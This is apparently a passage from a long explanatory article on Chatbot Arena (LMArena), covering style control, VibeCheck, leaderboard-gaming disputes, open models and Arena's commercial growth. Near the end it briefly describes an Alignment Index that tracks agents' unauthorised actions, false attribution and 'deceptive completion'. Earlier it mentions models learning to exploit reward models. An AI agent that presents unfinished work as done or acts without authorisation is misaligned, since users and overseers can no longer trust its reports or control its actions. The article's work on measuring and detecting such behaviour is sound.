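| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell well behind much larger models they had been level with. This matched what many users had been saying, that GPT-4o-mini ranked too high and Claude too low.

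The main objection to style control is that style can be part of quality. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and better, and headings can make a long answer easier to use. LMSYS itself raised the point about explanations. Its data were observational, so the regression can't separate a liking for length from a liking for something that tends to come with it. If people like what comes with length, style control penalises models that explain things well. Randomised trials that show the same answer in a longer and a shorter form would help settle this, and LMSYS said it hoped to run some.

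Style control can also correct too little, because it only adjusts for the features it measures. Counting headings, for example, doesn't detect flattery or jokes. A later extension, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji counts and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, after the team noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. The ordinary and style-controlled rankings are probably best read together. If a model ranks much lower with style control, much of its ordinary rank comes from features that a particular reader may or may not find useful.

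### One score for every kind of question

A single score also averages over very different tasks. Chiang and colleagues had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. Someone who wants film recommendations would learn little from the average.

The site first addressed this with category rankings, which apply the same method to a subset of the votes, such as those on coding or those in French. By mid-2024 there were more than ten categories, and coding alone had about 280,000 votes, but small categories have wide confidence intervals. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a 2025 method from the Arena team, trains a language model to read a prompt and predict a Bradley-Terry score for each chatbot on that prompt. It can rank chatbots on a prompt nobody has voted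 on, but that ranking is a prediction and reflects whatever biases the voters had.

### VibeCheck

None of these methods can discover a trait that nobody had listed. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, tried to automate that step. Gonzalez is the last of the five authors. They define a vibe as an axis along which people can see two texts differ, such as from formal to friendly. VibeCheck compares two models in four steps:

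1. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes axes, describing the low and high end of each. VibeCheck keeps the ones that come up most often.
2. Two cheaper LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, decide which answer is higher on each axis. The score is 1, −1 or, for no difference, 0. As in the MT-Bench study, a verdict that flips with the order of the answers counts as a tie.
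3. VibeCheck drops the vibes that fail its tests.
4. It collects the answers whose author it still can't identify from the remaining vibes, and asks for new axes that would separate them. The experiments ran three rounds.

A useful vibe should meet three criteria. First, it should be well defined, meaning that the two judges agree. VibeCheck measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and sets a lenient cut-off of 0.2. Second, the vibe should differentiate the models. If model A is friendlier in 50% of cases, less friendly in 20% and equal in the rest, the average score is 0.3, above the cut-off of 0.05. Third, it should be user-aligned, meaning that it helps predict which answer people prefer. VibeCheck measures this but sets no cut-off. Dunlap and colleagues assumed that the proposals would be relevant because the prompt had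 asked for useful ones.

Dunlap and colleagues first tried VibeCheck on an older dataset of answers by people and by ChatGPT, where 200 annotators had already described how the two differed. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including ChatGPT's formality and its longer answers. It missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that ChatGPT takes questions too literally. They blamed the GPT model that proposes the vibes, since GPT models have these weaknesses themselves.

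The main test in VibeCheck used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was about as popular as the other two models, although they did better on benchmarks such as MMLU. VibeCheck found that Llama was funnier and more conversational, used more bold and italic text, gave more examples and commented less on ethics. Voters tended to prefer funnier, more heavily formatted and less moralising answers, which could explain part of Llama's popularity.

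Dunlap and colleagues then used ten vibes to predict, on held-out comparisons, which model wrote an answer and which answer won the vote. As a baseline, they repeated this with ten general traits that GPT-4o had listed without seeing the answers. The last column gives the accuracy of always picking the side that won more votes.

| Votes | Model identity: VibeCheck / preset list | Vote: VibeCheck / preset list | Vote: constant bet |
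|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% / 72% | 59% / 61% | 50% |
| Science, maths and coding | 69% / 66% | 57% / 58% | 56% |
| Writing and chat | 77% / 75% | 62% / 59% | 57% |

The paper's abstract reports that VibeCheck predicts votes with 61% accuracy, but the results table gives that figure for the preset list. The difference is only about 15 of 839 comparisons, so neither list is clearly better at predicting votes. VibeCheck is better at telling the models apart. Extra rounds of discovery raised its accuracy at that task from 69% to 80% but didn't change its accuracy at predicting votes. This makes sense because the system looks for new vibes in comparisons where it has failed to identify the model.

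The models therefore had recognisable styles, but style was a poor guide to which model would win a particular vote. On technical questions, it was hardly better than always predicting that Llama would lose. This is partly because votes are noisy, so no method could predict them all. Correctness presumably explains some of the rest, and VibeCheck doesn't measure it directly. The study doesn't show that Arena votes are mostly about style. The correlations it found may not even be causal, because, as Dunlap and colleagues point out, an accurate answer may seem more engaging because it is accurate.

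They removed that problem in a test on mathematics by keeping only questions that both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B had answered correctly. GPT-4o still won 76% of the comparisons, and the vibes predicted the winner 73% of the time. Llama seemed to lose because it over-explained. But the voters were LLM judges, and one of them was GPT-4o itself. In a similar test on image captions, the judges did not see the images, and they preferred GPT-4V's atmospheric stories to Gemini's plainer descriptions 80% of the time. VibeCheck can also produce different vibes each time it runs, and its cheap judges are often wrong.

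### From votes back to training data

Dunlap's dissertation extends this work to the image section, applying style control to answers about pictures and adding a term for how many people, places and things an answer names. Captions were the most sensitive to style. Visitors called both captions bad only 11% of the time, compared with 31% for homework questions, and Dunlap suggests that people fall back on style when both answers are acceptable. Some models that wrote unusually long answers dropped in most categories under style control, which she describes as possible "preference hacking".

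The other extension replaces most of the LLM calls in a system like VibeCheck with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a concept that people can name. Dunlap passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which features became active in each. Comparing how often a feature appears in two models' answers shows how the models differ, and this took between an eighth and a half of the tokens that the LLM-based methods needed. Grok-4, for example, asked what an ambiguous question meant and invited the user to reply more often than other leading models did.

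Researchers can use the same features to trace a model's habit to its training data. The open model Tülu 3 sometimes ended its answers with "I hope it is correct". Dunlap found that the phrase was associated with mathematical prompts containing lists and formula notation in the model's fine-tuning data. She then wrote new prompts to test which of these features triggered it. She proposes using this kind of analysis during training to notice when a model has found an easy way to get high scores from its reward model, and to correct the reward before the habit sets in.

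## Where does he stand on open models and AI policy, and how open was Chatbot Arena?

Gonzalez wants open models to succeed, but in 2023 he expected the best models to stay closed because they cost so much to build and run. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard his group started, was only partly open. Its code and much of its data were public, but companies could test many unreleased models in private, and outsiders saw only the scores of the ones they released.

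### Why he expected closed models to lead

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, subject to its licence. Gonzalez told SuperDataScience in August 2023 that openness is "critical to advancing the field", and that Berkeley's labs had always tried to release working software along with their papers. He worried about money, because building a base model and collecting the human judgments that RLHF needs are expensive, and somebody then has to pay for the graphics chips that serve the finished model.

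Gonzalez compared the language model market to web search. Search also takes a lot of data and computing, skilled engineers and safety systems. A few large companies run the major search engines and keep them closed, but open-source search software does well in a smaller role, inside companies and other products. He expected open language models to find a similar place. For example, a university might want a model that gives feedback on Python exercises, and would need to be able to control and modify the model even if it paid someone else to host it.

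"I would love it if I was wrong," he added. Models might become far cheaper to run, or open-source developers might learn to build on each other's models as they do on each other's code. Vicuna had improved on LLaMA, but he doubted that repeated fine-tuning would keep making a model better. When his students trained Gorilla on too many programming interfaces, its results got worse. A model trained on new data tends to forget the old, so its developers have to pay to repeat earlier training.

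Gonzalez planned to keep working on open models anyway, though he accepted that "the best models in the world probably won't be mine". He hoped that findings from small models would influence the big companies. Sky-T1, which Berkeley's Sky Computing lab released in January 2025, is an example of such work. The team fine-tuned an open-weight model from Alibaba on about 17,000 worked solutions written by another Alibaba model. The training cost less than $450, and the result roughly matched an early version of OpenAI's o1 on some mathematics and coding tests. The team published the weights, data and code. As with Vicuna, though, a large company had already paid for the base model.

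### Releasing the conversations

In July 2023 LMSYS published 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, along with users' votes on them. Gonzalez called the release "nerve-wracking". The group had wanted to publish the data much sooner but first had to remove personal information. It kept offensive conversations, including ones that the site's own filters would have stopped, and included the filters' labels so that researchers could study how chatbots respond to such content. Gonzalez also hoped that the votes would help people design better reward models.

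LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of one million conversations with 25 models, followed in September 2023, and Gonzalez co-wrote the paper on it. Releases like these let outsiders study what people ask chatbots, which had mostly been visible only to the companies running them. They also gave all developers, even those without a popular chatbot, some examples to train on.

### The California report, and AI risk

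In June 2025 a working group convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published the state's report on policy for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Newsom had asked for expert advice in 2024 after vetoing SB 1047, a bill on the safety of such models. Gonzalez was one of five senior advisors and not a lead writer, so the report is weak evidence of his personal views.

The report recommends that developers disclose more about their training data, safety and security practices, and pre-release tests, and that someone check these disclosures. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers, giving legal protection to outside researchers who test models in good faith, and having the state collect reports of harmful incidents. Newsom's office said that SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, built on these recommendations. The law requires large developers to publish their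 safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require independent audits, but developers must disclose how much they involved outside evaluators.

Gonzalez seems to have made no public statement on catastrophic risk from AI. When SuperDataScience asked what he hoped to see in his lifetime, he talked about AI helping to design materials that capture carbon, a project on which his group had "failed so far". He also mentioned medicine and cars that don't crash. On education, he was more interested in helping students use AI tools well than worried about the damage. He and his former student Vikram Sreekanti write a newsletter, *The AI Frontier*, and in August and September 2025 they wrote mainly about AI products, adoption and the market.

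### Llama 4 Maverick

Chatbot Arena is the kind of outside evaluator that such policies rely on, and in April 2025 its own practices came under scrutiny. Meta had just released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, and one of them, Maverick, had reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were confused because they didn't find it that good. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* (2025), the explanation may be that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

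LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called, put most of the blame on Meta. In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles (paired comparisons) and added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

### Private tests and the best score

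Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Maverick was part of a wider problem. They combined records of two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also used a script to collect 5,800 battles, and inferred who had made the anonymous models from the models' answers about their identity. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study began when Cohere noticed that one of its models was getting few battles. The paper discloses this, and most of its main figures don't depend on trusting Cohere.

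Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the site's image section. Google tested ten, and academic labs tested none. A company that tests many variants and releases the highest scorer tends to get an inflated score, because luck affects every score and probably helped the highest one. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

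LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that can choose between the two scores benefits from that noise.

The main dispute was how much a company gains by testing several variants and picking the best. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that the gain depended on how widely the simulated scores were spread, which the researchers had simply chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size, because a score based on 3,000 votes has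 a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

But variants usually aren't identical. Suppose a company has a dozen versions that reason equally well but differ in tone. Private testing will find the one whose tone voters like best, and new votes will confirm its lead because voters do prefer it. LMArena said that any substantial gain must come from real improvement, and that helping providers find their best models is "a good thing". Its argument holds only if being liked on Chatbot Arena is the same as being better, and the Maverick case suggests it isn't.

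Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that LMArena's first public replies did not address this point. LMArena had stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released, but this lets the company choose its best-scoring variant and keep the other scores private. Willison wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores.

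The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. LMArena did not dispute the count of 27, but it said that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could submit as many as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere with nine such tests in 2025, more than it did for xAI or OpenAI. So LMArena had disclosed that private tests existed. However, it also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that providers could test several variants, which implies that the old version had not.

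### Who got the data

Every battle also sends a visitor's prompt to two model providers, who can learn from it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source ones, whose makers release more than the weights. When Cohere ran three private variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

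LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not about 9%. The figures differ mainly because LMArena counted models such as Llama and Gemma as open, while the 9% figure excludes them. Adding those models' 29.7% share to the 8.9% gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Closed models got about 60% of the data on either count.

Part of the imbalance came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest rate for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Extra battles don't raise a model's score directly, because the scoring formula corrects for them, but they give its maker more data.

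To test how useful Chatbot Arena data was for training, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with Llama-3.1-8B's on Arena-Hard, a benchmark the Berkeley group had built from Arena visitors' prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
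|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a gain of "up to 112%", is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed benchmark with no human votes, so the figure is weak evidence about Chatbot Arena itself. The objection is fair, but it is awkward for LMArena because the benchmark's creators had promoted Arena-Hard for closely matching the site's rankings. The experiment probably does show that Arena data helps a model with Arena-style questions, though the data did not improve performance on MMLU. The prompts also repeat more than one would expect of a test that visitors write fresh every day. In January, 7.3% of the prompts Cohere had received in December 2024 appeared again word for word.

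LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles. This affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones, a modest difference. Retirement can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change afterwards, because the retired model keeps a score from the old mix of questions. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%. In a simulation with four imaginary models, retiring one halfway through such a shift changed the order of the others. The researchers chose win rates that made this likely, so the size of the effect on the real site is unknown.

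### What LMArena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The right-hand column gives the rules as of 30 April 2026, from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The site had shortened its name to Arena by then.

| Recommendation | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the provider |
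| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several allowed, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportions | No such quota |
| Choose pairs where more votes would reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Arena has changed its rules to address lucky scores and swapped models. It now marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. It had at first planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that wants an early score for a model that isn't public yet must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ, which would have caught Maverick. But a company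 can still try many variants and release the one that voters like best, and the rules don't require it to say how many it tried.

Arena promised to share less of its data in 2026 than in 2025, but it has become more open about its methods. In mid-2025 LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that from 1 July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that others could reproduce it. The April 2026 rules promise only "a fraction of the data", although they say outsiders can use it to audit the rankings. In May 2026 Arena announced that it had started using votes from a new type of battle, and that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. It published its correction in the *Leaderboard Changelog*.

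### From research project to company

The project became a company in April 2025. Its listed founders are Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica; Gonzalez is not among them. In its 2025 funding announcement, LMArena promised that the site would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". Gonzalez's employer, the University of California, has a stake in the company. Its investment office co-led the Series A round, which valued LMArena at $1.7 billion, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). A further $200 million in October 2026 raised the valuation to $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

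The company's main product, AI Evaluations, gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with the site's users. By June 2026, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. That doesn't mean they can buy a better rank, but it makes releasing enough data for an outside audit more important than when students ran the site.

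Arena also ranks models by measures other than votes on pairs of answers. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks them on longer jobs such as writing software or researching a topic. Arena says it assigns each session a random model, then compares each model's average result with the average across all models. If users marked 60% of tasks as successful with one model and 50% across all models, that model's effect would be 10 percentage points. The first version averaged five such measures: whether the user approved the result, whether praise outnumbered complaints, how well the model handled corrections, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

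On 8 October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, a leaderboard of how often agents misbehave in real sessions. Its signals include unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", which presumably means presenting unfinished work as finished. The name suggests something broader than these failures, which are mostly about whether a user can rely on the agent. The signals are still a useful addition, because a user who doesn't notice that an agent has misled them may well click "approve".

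Arena therefore has to find such cases in the session records, and it can make mistakes. Until 12 October, its measure of failed commands used simple rules that sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. Arena replaced the rules with an LLM judge, and many models' positions shifted.
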